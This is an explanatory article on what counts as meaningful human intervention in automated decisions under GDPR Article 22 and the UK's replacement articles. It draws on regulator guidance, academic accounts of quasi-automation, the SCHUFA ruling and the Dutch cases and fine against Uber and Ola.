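# Meaningful human intervention in automated decisions and the human governance of algorithms

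## What counts as an automated decision and as human intervention

Automated decision-making means making decisions about people by technical means, without a person meaningfully weighing the outcome. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, online platforms to suspend drivers, and public authorities to assess benefit claims. Laws in the European Union and elsewhere restrict it when the decision seriously affects someone, often by giving a human some part in the process. The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers and regulators broadly agree that human involvement must be "meaningful", but they disagree about what makes it so, partly because people can enter an automated process at different points and for different reasons.

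### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank's software uses her income, debts and payment history to calculate a score, which estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank can use this software in its lending decisions in several ways.

A lender might have a loan officer open an applicant's file, read the score alongside her payslips and bank statements, and decide. In this case, the software provides decision support, meaning it scores or recommends while a person formally decides. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, because every application must pass through a person before it reaches an outcome.

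Or the bank might set a threshold. Every application that scores below it gets a refusal within seconds, before any employee looks at it. If the applicant objects, she can ask for a person to review it. Here the refusal is an automated decision and the human is out of the loop. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, also call this a human "on request", which is perhaps more helpful because a person does get involved if the applicant insists.

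Finally, the bank might let the software decide every application while an employee monitors refusal rates and unusual patterns on a screen. The employee, known as a human on the loop, can hold back an output before it takes effect or switch the system off. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats supervision of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still step in before anyone comes to harm.

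The loan officer and the employee who reviews a decision on request both carry out human intervention: they examine an individual output and can change the decision, before or after it takes effect. The employee at the screen carries out human oversight, the wider activity of supervising a system, which may or may not include intervening in a given case. The word "overseer" covers all of these people. If the employee at the screen opens the woman's application and reconsiders it, a person has intervened in her case, but not in the thousands of others that nobody opens. The bank therefore cannot argue that its refusals are not automated just because the employee is there. The EDPS lists this inference among the common mistakes about oversight.

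Decision support can also amount to automated decision-making in practice. The loan officer may have two minutes for each file and may have learned that departing from the score leads to awkward questions. People also tend to accept automated outputs without enough independent checking, which is known as automation bias. The EDPS argues that if an overseer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls such cases "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

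The EDPS proposes that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and that they organise oversight accordingly. It does not conclude that all recommendation systems are automated decision-makers. It offers the proposal as practical guidance and disclaims any interpretation of the law, which is set out in the GDPR.

### Article 22, step by step

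Paragraph 1 of the article gives a person "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for this right to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The bank's automatic refusal meets all three. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an agency's credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

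The wording suggests a right that the applicant would have to invoke. But the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued guidelines on the article in 2017, read it as a prohibition that binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains. Lazcoz and de Hert report that most legal writers and two Dutch district courts have taken the same view, though the scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 for reading it as a right to object. On Tosoni's reading, the bank may refuse loans automatically until a customer objects, whereas on the Working Party's it needs a legal ground for automating before the first application comes in.

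Paragraph 2 supplies the possible grounds, as exceptions to the prohibition. The bank may automate the decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the applicant explicitly consents.

Where the bank relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires it to give the applicant at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it managed its riders by algorithm under the contract exception without adequate safeguards of this kind.

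Paragraph 3 does not reach decisions that a statute authorises. For those the article asks only for "suitable measures", and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that it leaves open what would be suitable; the member states have answered in different ways. The result is somewhat odd. On the article's own text, a customer whose bank refuses a loan automatically has a firmer claim to a human reviewer than a citizen whose benefit an authority stops automatically under a statute, although the second may well have more to lose. (Recital 71 mentions human intervention for all three exceptions, but recitals do not bind.)

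Paragraph 4 then narrows the exceptions by barring automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it on grounds of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. The legal scholar Maja Brkan compared the article, with its many exceptions and limits on those exceptions, to Swiss cheese.

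### The wording in December 2026

The 2016 text of Article 22 is still in force but may soon be replaced. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, the new version would provide that a decision with serious effects may rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reads this as a move away from a general ban.

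"Only where" and "not unless" are logically equivalent, so the new phrasing would keep a prohibition with three exceptions, though losing the word "right" might matter in court. The change to the contract exception is more substantial. At present one can object that automation is never strictly "necessary" for a loan contract, because a loan officer could decide the application just as well. The Commission's version would remove that objection, since the decision could count as necessary whether or not a human could have taken it. The bank could then more easily decide the woman's loan application by the threshold instead of using a loan officer, and she would get a human reviewer only if she asked for one.

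The member states have resisted part of this. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The clarification about necessity remained in a draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under one of its recitals, the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent the controller (the organisation answerable for the processing, here the bank) from automating it. The governments settled their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). But White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament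 has its own position. The GDPR changes were still only a proposal on 17 November, when Turki reported on them in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. On 5 February 2026, it replaced Article 22 with four new articles. According to Rijo's summary, these permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where the decisions involve sensitive data.

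### Why the same act does two jobs

Human intervention has two roles in this scheme. If the loan officer intervenes before the bank decides, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing and falls outside the prohibition. If the bank decides automatically under an exception, the applicant can demand human intervention afterwards as a remedy. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that the Working Party's guidance on what makes intervention meaningful applies equally to both. She adds that the remedy must come from a human. Paragraph 3 does not specify who should hear the applicant's objection, but it would make little sense for another automated process to have the final say on an automated decision.

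The two jobs conflict, and the applicant may be worse off because a human was involved. Once the loan officer's involvement counts, the safeguards of paragraph 3 no longer apply, so the applicant cannot use Article 22 to demand a second look or contest the result. She may not even learn that software scored her. The GDPR obliges controllers to disclose automated decision-making and the logic behind it, but Levitina observes that a controller can read that duty narrowly and conclude that it does not apply where a person took part. Lazcoz and de Hert make the related point that no individual right gives her any information about the human in the loop. The GDPR's general principles still govern the bank's use of her data, but if the officer approved every score without reading it, she would have great difficulty finding out.

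An organisation therefore has a reason to employ overseers other than improving its decisions. It has to pay a person to click "confirm", but if the click counts as intervention, the organisation escapes the prohibition, the need for an exception, and the duty to provide a reviewer on request. Whether the click counts depends on how demanding the standard for intervention is, but Article 22 does not state a standard or use the word "meaningful". The Working Party introduced the standard in its guidelines, which require, in brief, that someone with the power to change the decision actually considers the relevant information.

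### Data shadows and abdicated responsibility

The rule predates the GDPR by almost forty years. A French law of 6 January 1978 barred court decisions that assessed a person's behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea well beyond the courts, to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. Where a contract decision went against the person, the directive required suitable measures, such as arrangements that let the person put their point of view, but it did not mention a right to human intervention. The GDPR added that right, along with the exception for explicit consent. Of the two functions that intervention now has, the remedy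 is therefore the more recent, at least in the express wording of the law.

The Commission recorded two fears behind Article 15 in the papers that accompanied its drafts. The first, in 1990, was that people would lose any capacity to influence decisions about them if powerful institutions, which were compiling extensive profiles, decided on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone. The woman with the loan application, for example, knows why she missed three instalments in one year, but her payment history does not contain the reason, and she has no chance to explain it if the lender simply applies a threshold.

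By 1992, when it amended the proposal, the Commission feared that the results of increasingly sophisticated software would look objective and indisputable, and that human decision-makers would give them too much weight and so abdicate their own responsibility. This can happen even when a human, such as a loan officer, is already involved in the decision. The Commission thus anticipated by many years what the literature on automation bias would describe. Its concern also implies that adding a person to the process is not enough. Lazcoz and de Hert find two grounds for human intervention in these documents, letting people contest decisions and keeping controllers accountable for them. They consider accountability more important.

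Neither fear led to much enforcement. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented, and they think Article 22 has so far been a second-class right too. The EU nonetheless included similar provisions in its 2016 directives on data protection in law enforcement and on airline passenger records.

### Two meanings of "meaningful"

The Working Party called for meaningful intervention, as opposed to a token gesture. On this reading, a loan officer, for example, must actually consider the case and be able to decide it differently, but the decision doesn't have to be a good one.

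The EDPS uses the word for something more ambitious. Meaningful oversight, in its 2025 definition, is active involvement "that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system". Here the word describes a result. (The EDPS defines "effective" oversight separately, as having a tangible positive impact on outcomes, but the two definitions largely overlap.)

The difference is easy to miss because both definitions exclude the rubber stamp. A conscientious loan officer might read every file, think hard, override the score in one case out of ten, and be wrong more often than the software in those cases. This officer's intervention is meaningful by the Working Party's standard but not by the EDPS's, because the bank would decide better without it. The two standards also require different evidence. A record of what the officer read and did may be enough to settle whether a single review was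 real, but finding out whether review improves decisions requires many cases and an independent measure of a good decision. In lending, that measure is partly missing because the bank learns which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

This ambiguity recurs throughout the debate, and the words "narrow" and "broad" are also used loosely. Some writers use them to separate a technical sense of "human in the loop", in which a person occupies a step in the process, from a normative sense, in which a person ought to have control over the outcome and answer for it. The more important distinction for the law of automated decisions is between narrow accounts, which set requirements only for the intervention and its organisation, and broad accounts, which also set requirements for the overseer as a person.

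There are four main positions on what counts as meaningful human intervention. Under the Working Party's approach, someone with the authority to change the decision must actually have examined the case. Lazcoz and de Hert place the burden on the organisation, which must be able to show that its review works, using documented assessments over the life of the system. A broader view, which the EU's AI Act adopts for high-risk systems, requires overseers to have the knowledge and skill to judge both the case and the system. Levitina goes furthest and asks organisations to set criteria for the overseer's moral character as well. Sceptics, among them the legal scholar Karen Yeung, doubt all four positions because they do not think anyone can systematically rely on human beings to correct the mistakes of automated systems.

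## The view that the intervention itself is the test

On the narrowest account, the only test is whether someone had the power to change the decision and actually examined the case. This account comes from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party finalised on 6 February 2018. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines, and regulators still use them as their starting point.

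### The Working Party's conditions

The guidelines deal with the matter in a few sentences, which contain four conditions:

- The controller must not fabricate human involvement to escape Article 22.
- The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.
- The overseer must consider all the relevant data.
- The overseer must have an actual influence on the result. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles has none.

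A loan officer can fail each of these separately. The bank may print the officer's name under refusals the officer never saw. The software may let the officer add a comment but not change the outcome. The officer may see the score without the payslips, or see everything and still approve every score.

But a person can influence a decision without disagreeing with the automated result. In the Working Party's example, an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in making the final decision. That decision is not based solely on automated processing, presumably even if the person agrees with the recommendation. A bank officer influences the result by reading the payslips before confirming a refusal, but not by confirming it because the score is low, and the entry in the bank's records is the same in either case.

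Brkan (2018), in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, explains why merely having the power to change a decision is not enough. If it were, an organisation could make human involvement compulsory and still leave the real decision to the machine, which would give the people affected too little protection. Brkan therefore requires the human to verify the output and assess its substance, using the machine only as decision support.

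The word "competence" in the second condition is ambiguous. It can mean legal power, as when a court has competence over a case, or ability. In a parallel passage, on the review that a person may request after an automated decision, the Working Party wrote "authority and capability" instead. That passage also calls for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Binns and Gallo quote it in *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, a 2019 article for the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. If competence means legal power, the condition concerns only the overseer's role. If it means ability, the guidelines already require something of the overseer as a person, and the account is less narrow than it looks.

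### The Spanish agency's list

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, chose the first meaning. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* (2024) is a checklist for organisations, and the first item, "competence", is the authority or assigned task that lets someone alter the outcome. In the agency's example, a judge decides whether to grant a prisoner parole, and the report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. A prison officer carries out the decision but cannot change it or the prediction. The officer's role does not count as intervention, even if the officer knows the prisoner better than anyone and reads the report closely.

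The second item is preparation and training. The overseer must be able to evaluate the decision and the factors behind it, and must know what the system can and cannot do. For example, a health professional needs to work in the relevant specialty to dispute an automated diagnosis. The agency adds that basic training may not be enough, because a particular kind of decision can have peculiarities that appear only in real conditions.

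The third item, independence and diligence, concerns pressure on overseers. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many outputs they can dispute, or make trouble for those who do. Even without pressure, overseers may defer to the system out of what the agency calls a bias of authority. The agency proposes reviewing the decision process continuously and, in some cases, having more than one person supervise.

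The last item is means, which the agency divides into four:

- **Procedure.** The overseer must be able to step in before the decision takes effect, and the software must permit it. Where a system decides on the spot whether someone may board a flight or enter a gym, there may be no time for this.
- **Information.** The overseer needs the person's data and should know how the organisation collected it, what data the model implicitly contains, and what context the system left out. The overseer may also judge that the case calls for further data.
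- **Tools.** The overseer needs applications that can analyse the information in the format the system uses, or convert it, and sometimes a supporting team.
- **Time.** The overseer needs enough of it for each decision.

To illustrate the last of these, the agency imagines an overseer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. That is 10,000 pages in eight hours, or about 21 pages a minute, which leaves just under three seconds a page. The agency considers this generally unfeasible, even if the overseer has no other duties. At two minutes a page, the reports would take 333 hours, so the organisation would need about 42 full-time overseers. The example is extreme, but anyone can do the same calculation for a real office from its number of cases, their length and its staff hours.

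This list already partly concerns the person who intervenes. A hospital could give an untrained employee full authority and unlimited time and still fail on the second item. Diligence is even closer to a personal quality, although the agency expects the organisation to secure it by reviewing its process and does not suggest examining anyone's conscience. The Dutch regulator has moved in a similar direction. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the regulator's July 2025 guidance includes questions about people as well as technology, design, process and governance. The regulator also expects assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

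### Quasi-automation

The Spanish list sets out what organisations should provide, and Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes what happens when an organisation provides too little. Wagner defines quasi-automation as including humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. Lawmakers who restrict full automation tend to assume that a human in the loop will check the results. Adding a human who cannot check them lifts the restriction but hardly changes the decision.

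In one of Wagner's cases, border police use software that combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a group of criminals. Officers choose the probability at which they search someone, and in theory they may ignore any given lead. But according to Frontex, the EU's border agency, a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Officers also have a reason to follow every lead, because each search tests the system's hypothesis and helps the police to calibrate it. They can adjust the software afterwards, which is a form of control, but by then the traveller has already been searched. Wagner's evidence that officers do not ignore leads in practice comes partly from conversations with people who know the field, so it is only suggestive.

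Another of Wagner's cases is content moderation at Facebook. Contractors had a few seconds for each image, software largely determined which complaints reached them, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suggests that the company employed them partly to give the impression that humans were in charge. The remaining case, the driver of a partly self-driving car, lies outside Article 22 but clearly shows the problem of having too little time to intervene. Drivers need around 10 seconds for a basic takeover and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies.

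From these cases Wagner draws seven criteria. Four of them (time, qualification, access to information and the authority to change the decision) largely match the Spanish list. The others are less obvious:

- **Liability.** The more legal blame falls on the operator when the system fails, the likelier it is that the organisation put a person there to take the blame. Border police answer personally for mistaken searches, on Wagner's account, while no framework makes the software's developers answer for theirs.
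- **Support.** Moderators see disturbing material all day. An employer that provides psychological and other support is more likely to want their judgement.
- **Adaptation.** The more the operator has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the operator, the more the process resembles automation.

Wagner treats most of these as matters of degree, but a lawyer applying Article 22 must eventually decide whether a decision was automated.

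The criterion of authority also goes further than the Working Party's. Wagner thinks operators should change decisions "on a regular basis", and that someone who almost always agrees with the machine probably has too little agency. Near-constant agreement is a useful warning sign, but requiring regular changes would be a poor rule. Suppose a bank's score is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the loan officer corrects every error. A batch of 30 files has about a 55 per cent chance of containing no errors, so 30 agreements in a row prove little. Agreement on all of 1,000 files, however, would strongly suggest that the officer was not correcting errors. A regulator can therefore learn something from override rates across many files, but a bank that required its officers to override a fixed share of scores would only be fabricating involvement in another way.

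Wagner proposes extending the rules for fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones. Employers would then gain nothing from a human who cannot intervene. They might stop employing such people, or give them the time and training to make real decisions, which Wagner hopes would also improve their working conditions.

### The case for going no further

There is a case for asking no more of an organisation that satisfies these conditions. Koulu (2020) observes in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that human oversight attracts lawyers because it is an "easily implementable and observable procedural safeguard". Koulu is critical of this attraction, but there are good reasons for it. A bank planning a lending process needs to know beforehand whether its officers' work will count as meaningful intervention. It can find out, at least roughly, by looking at what the officers are allowed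 to change, what they see and how long they have.

A regulator can check the same things afterwards without relying on the officer's own account of how carefully they thought. Job descriptions and software permissions show who could alter an outcome, and system logs show when an officer opened a file and for how long. Binns and Gallo write that organisations should record every decision an AI system makes, whether the person affected asked for human intervention or contested the result, and whether the decision changed.

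The test also applies equally to a tax inspector, a bank clerk and a platform's support agent, and it doesn't require judging their personal qualities. If the law made a decision's validity depend on the overseer's integrity, someone would have to judge that integrity by some standard, and the overseer would want a chance to reply. An employer could use the requirement to get rid of staff who overrode the system too often. The applicant might gain very little, because she can show that the overseer had only, say, 12 seconds to review her case, but can hardly prove from outside that the overseer lacked prudence.

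This case is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because the test is predictable only in extreme cases. A five-second click clearly fails and an hour with the full file clearly passes, but many real arrangements fall in between. Lazcoz and de Hert ask whether the word "meaningful" settles disputes or just lifts them "to another level of vagueness". They would write the word into Article 22 itself and have the EDPB explain it in new guidelines. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offered tools for deciding when intervention could be meaningful, which suggests that organisations were still unsure after seven years of the Working Party's wording. The proposed rewriting of the article has not removed the uncertainty either. In 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS asked for clarification of the changes, as the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* records.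 A vague test of the intervention may still be easier to apply than a test of character, but the difference is one of degree.

### Compliance on paper

The features that make the test easy to check also make it easy to satisfy without meaningful review. Koulu warns that oversight could become an "empty procedural shell", a justification for using algorithms that gives no real protection to fundamental rights. For example, a bank can give its officers full authority, access to every document and four minutes for each file. The officers could spend those minutes waiting for the "confirm" button to become active, and the records would still look excellent even though nobody had reviewed the file.

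Defenders can reply that the Working Party excluded exactly this, because the officers have no actual influence on the result. They are right about the law, but influence is the one condition that the records do not show directly. The records show that a file was open, but not whether anybody considered it. Override rates help where there are enough cases, and written reasons might also help if officers do not reuse the same paragraph every time.

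The conditions are best understood as necessary for a real review, and the objection succeeds only against someone who treats them as sufficient. An officer with authority, information and four minutes may still fail to review the decision, but no officer can review it in three seconds. The EDPS thinks that just adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, but it often attributes the failures to inadequate implementation or a lack of control over the system.

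### The incentive to add a nominal human

Organisations have a financial reason to make human intervention a formality. Suppose a bank receives 50,000 loan applications a year. An employee who clicks "confirm" after five seconds on each will spend about 69 hours a year doing so, less than two working weeks. Reviewing each application properly for ten minutes would take more than 8,300 hours, the work of about five full-time employees. A witness discussing quasi-automation before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, described reviews this short, with somebody looking over the output for "three to five seconds" so that the organisation could evade legal rules.

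If the click counts as human intervention, the applicant loses her safeguards under Article 22 and the information rights that go with them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made this one of the main criticisms of the article, drawing on a German ruling under the old directive. Marco Almada, whom Lazcoz and de Hert also cite, points out that someone who cannot tell whether a human's part was real or nominal does not know which channel to use for a complaint, which may delay or prevent redress.

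Lazcoz and de Hert answer that the GDPR gives controllers no "wild card to fabricate human intervention". Under the guidelines, a controller that wants to avoid the prohibition must significantly increase the human's involvement, so the five-second click does not exempt it and the applicant keeps all her rights. They doubt the relevance of the German ruling, and Brkan's reading of the article supports them.

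The answer refutes the claim that a nominal human lawfully removes these rights, but the applicant may never learn that she still has them. It also doesn't help her if the officer really spends the ten minutes and still makes a mistake, since genuine involvement takes the decision outside Article 22. The Working Party calls it good practice to inform people anyway, but that gives them no right to be informed. Wagner's proposal would not help her either, because it extends the rules to quasi-automated decisions but not to decisions that a human actually made. To close this gap, legislators would have to make the rights depend on how serious the decision is, regardless of whether a person or a machine made it.

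### Data that nobody can weigh

Good faith is not enough to meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data. Lazcoz and de Hert quote the 2019 journal version of the same work, in which Brkan asks how "a human with limited capacities of data analysis" could justify departing from an algorithm's result. If the system only added up facts about one applicant, a person could repeat the sum. But a complex model may also draw on many other datasets and the relations between them, which the officer has no comparable way to assess. Binns and Gallo make a similar point about a model that uses hundreds of features in a non-linear way. People may be unable to review or contest a system that nobody can explain to them.

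One reply is that the officer does not have to repeat the calculation. Binns and Gallo describe two kinds of error that a challenge can expose even if no one repeats it. The person may be an outlier whose circumstances differ so much from those in the training data that the model's prediction is unreliable. Or the designers may have made a questionable choice, such as treating everyone between 20 and 39 as one age group when finer divisions would have produced quite different predictions. An officer who learns why the applicant missed three instalments may have good reason to depart from the score without understanding every correlation behind it.

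This works if "relevant data" means whatever bears on the individual case, but the AEPD's list also includes the data implicit in the model. On that stricter reading, no overseer could meaningfully review some systems. Defenders of the test would have to accept that if the bank used such a system, its decisions would count as automated despite its officers' review, and would need one of the exceptions. If the exception were contract or consent, the bank would also have to offer human intervention on request. The same standard applies there, and no one could meaningfully review the model after the decision if no one could do so before it. On this reading, the condition limits which models a bank may use for such decisions, as well as how it staffs them. Binns and Gallo draw the milder conclusion that organisations should consider from the design phase how interpretable a system must be for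 people to review it.

### Poor judgement within the rules

Two hypothetical loan officers have the same authority, training, information and time. One accepts an applicant's explanation for her missed instalments after checking it against a letter from her former employer. The other distrusts people from a certain part of town and refuses them even when their scores are good. Both examine the files and influence the results, so both interventions are meaningful under the Working Party's conditions.

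A defender of the narrow account can say that other laws deal with the second officer. Discrimination rules may forbid the refusals, and the bank remains responsible for what its employee does. Article 22 is meant only to ensure that a person, and not just a program, made the decision. Legal systems have long handled discretion this way. Koulu describes them as giving decision-makers enough freedom to be reasonable and sensitive to context, and tempering that freedom with due process and accountability.

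That division of labour is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the reasons for wanting a human at all. Koulu also takes up Karen Yeung's point that removing humans from a decision removes the human virtues that make rigid rules flexible. If those virtues are the reason for having a loan officer, a test that doesn't check for them can be passed by an officer who lacks them. Levitina reads the Spanish agency's attention to qualifications and diligence as a step towards assessing the person, but would also consider the overseer's moral character.

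## How courts, regulators and legislators apply the test

A court that applies the Working Party's conditions has to decide what particular employees did, usually from evidence that their employer controls. The Dutch courts faced this problem early, when drivers from Britain and Portugal sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. The drivers wanted explanations of decisions that had lost them money or work. The GDPR obliges a company to explain the logic of a decision if the decision is automated, so the drivers' claims depended largely on whether a person had taken a meaningful part.

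### Two employees in Kraków

The case against Ola was easier because no employee took part in the decisions at issue. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classed a trip as invalid. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that these deductions were automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its software flagged unusual activity, a specialist team in Kraków investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before it closed an account. In a judgment given the same day, the District Court accepted this description because the drivers had given it no sufficient reason to doubt it. The court also dismissed the complaint about the temporary block that the software imposed before anyone investigated. It thought that such a block had no lasting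 effect and so did not affect the drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the ruling on the closed accounts. It held that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than a symbolic act, so the closures were automated decisions and Uber had to explain them. Ola lost again, and the court ruled that Ola also had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers.

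Both rulings concerned the same team in Kraków, but the courts expected proof from different sides. In 2021 the drivers had to cast doubt on the work of an office they had never seen. In 2023 Uber, which held the records, had to show that its employees had really examined the cases. Describing the procedure was not enough, even if it involved two reviewers, since two people can approve a software flag as mechanically as one.

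Records can show that someone opened a file, but not whether they considered it. The court dealt with this difficulty in a practical way by relying on Uber's failure to prove a real review, so it did not need to find out what the employees had been thinking.

### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the human worked for a different company from the one that ran the software. A German lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the figure and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only supplied information for them. Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, and the applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the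 EU's Court of Justice.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency's automatic calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The decisive fact was the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice did not ask what the lender's staff had read or how long they had spent on the file.

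The Court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap. If only the lender had taken a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score came about, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that a person does not have to invoke individually, which favours the Working Party's reading over Tosoni's.

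The ruling lets an authority look for a pattern across many cases instead of reconstructing a single review. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with poor scores and refuses 990. Even if its loan officers opened every file, the bank would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. It could reply that the scores are accurate and that careful officers reached the same answers independently. That might be true, but the bank would need evidence, such as written reasons that rely on something other than the score.

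The judgment is less helpful on the remedy. If the score is the decision, the agency must ensure that the applicant can obtain human intervention where one of the exceptions requires it. An agency employee can correct the record of a debt that the applicant has already paid, but has not seen her payslips and cannot grant the loan. The applicant may therefore win a review and still have to persuade the bank.

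Authorities and courts have since applied the reasoning beyond SCHUFA and bank loans. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled against automated credit scoring indicators in September 2025. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### The €825 million fine

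The Dutch data protection authority turned to Uber again in 2026 and fined it €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the decision was dated 17 August and that the authority confirmed it on 21 August.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch authority's decision from 8 October 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority found that these were fully automated decisions in breach of Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, but no court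 has yet given a final ruling.

The "complete absence of human intervention" decided the case, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL had received the original complaint in 2020 from a human rights group acting for more than 170 drivers, and worked with the Dutch authority on the investigation.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Sterling that its policies include human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't measure how many people the practice affected. The authority also set the fine as a share of Uber's turnover. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's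 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4 per cent.

Despite its size, the decision does little to clarify what counts as meaningful intervention, because the authority found no overseer whose work it could assess. The published summary does not cover permanent closures for fraud, the decisions in which the Kraków team took part, so it leaves the Court of Appeal's standard unchanged.

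The decision may matter more for its treatment of temporary suspensions. In 2021 the District Court thought that a temporary block had too little effect to count. The authority counted temporary deactivations because drivers lost their Uber income during them. Its position is more convincing for anyone who depends on the app. If software locks a driver out on Friday evening and an employee restores the account on Monday, the review corrects the decision but does not return the weekend's earnings. If the authority's view survives the appeal, platforms will need either a person to review each suspension before it takes effect or an exception that lets them automate it.

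### The British articles

Lazcoz and de Hert wanted to add the word "meaningful" to Article 22, and the United Kingdom has put it into legislation. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision-maker relied on profiling, but the article sets no threshold for when that reliance is too great.

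The other three articles set out what follows from the definition:

- Article 22B keeps a restriction for significant decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may automate these only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
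- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation that a given arrangement does, or does not, amount to meaningful human involvement.

The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in the law blog Inside Privacy).

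A British bank can therefore use an automated threshold to refuse the woman's loan application without showing that automation is necessary for the contract, although it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using her data. She can then ask for a person to review the refusal. If a loan officer was meaningfully involved from the start, Article 22C gives her no safeguards. The bank has less incentive to add a nominal human than under the EU rule, because it may automate the decision anyway and would avoid only the safeguards. With sensitive data, the incentive is as strong as before, because human involvement can determine whether the decision is lawful at all.

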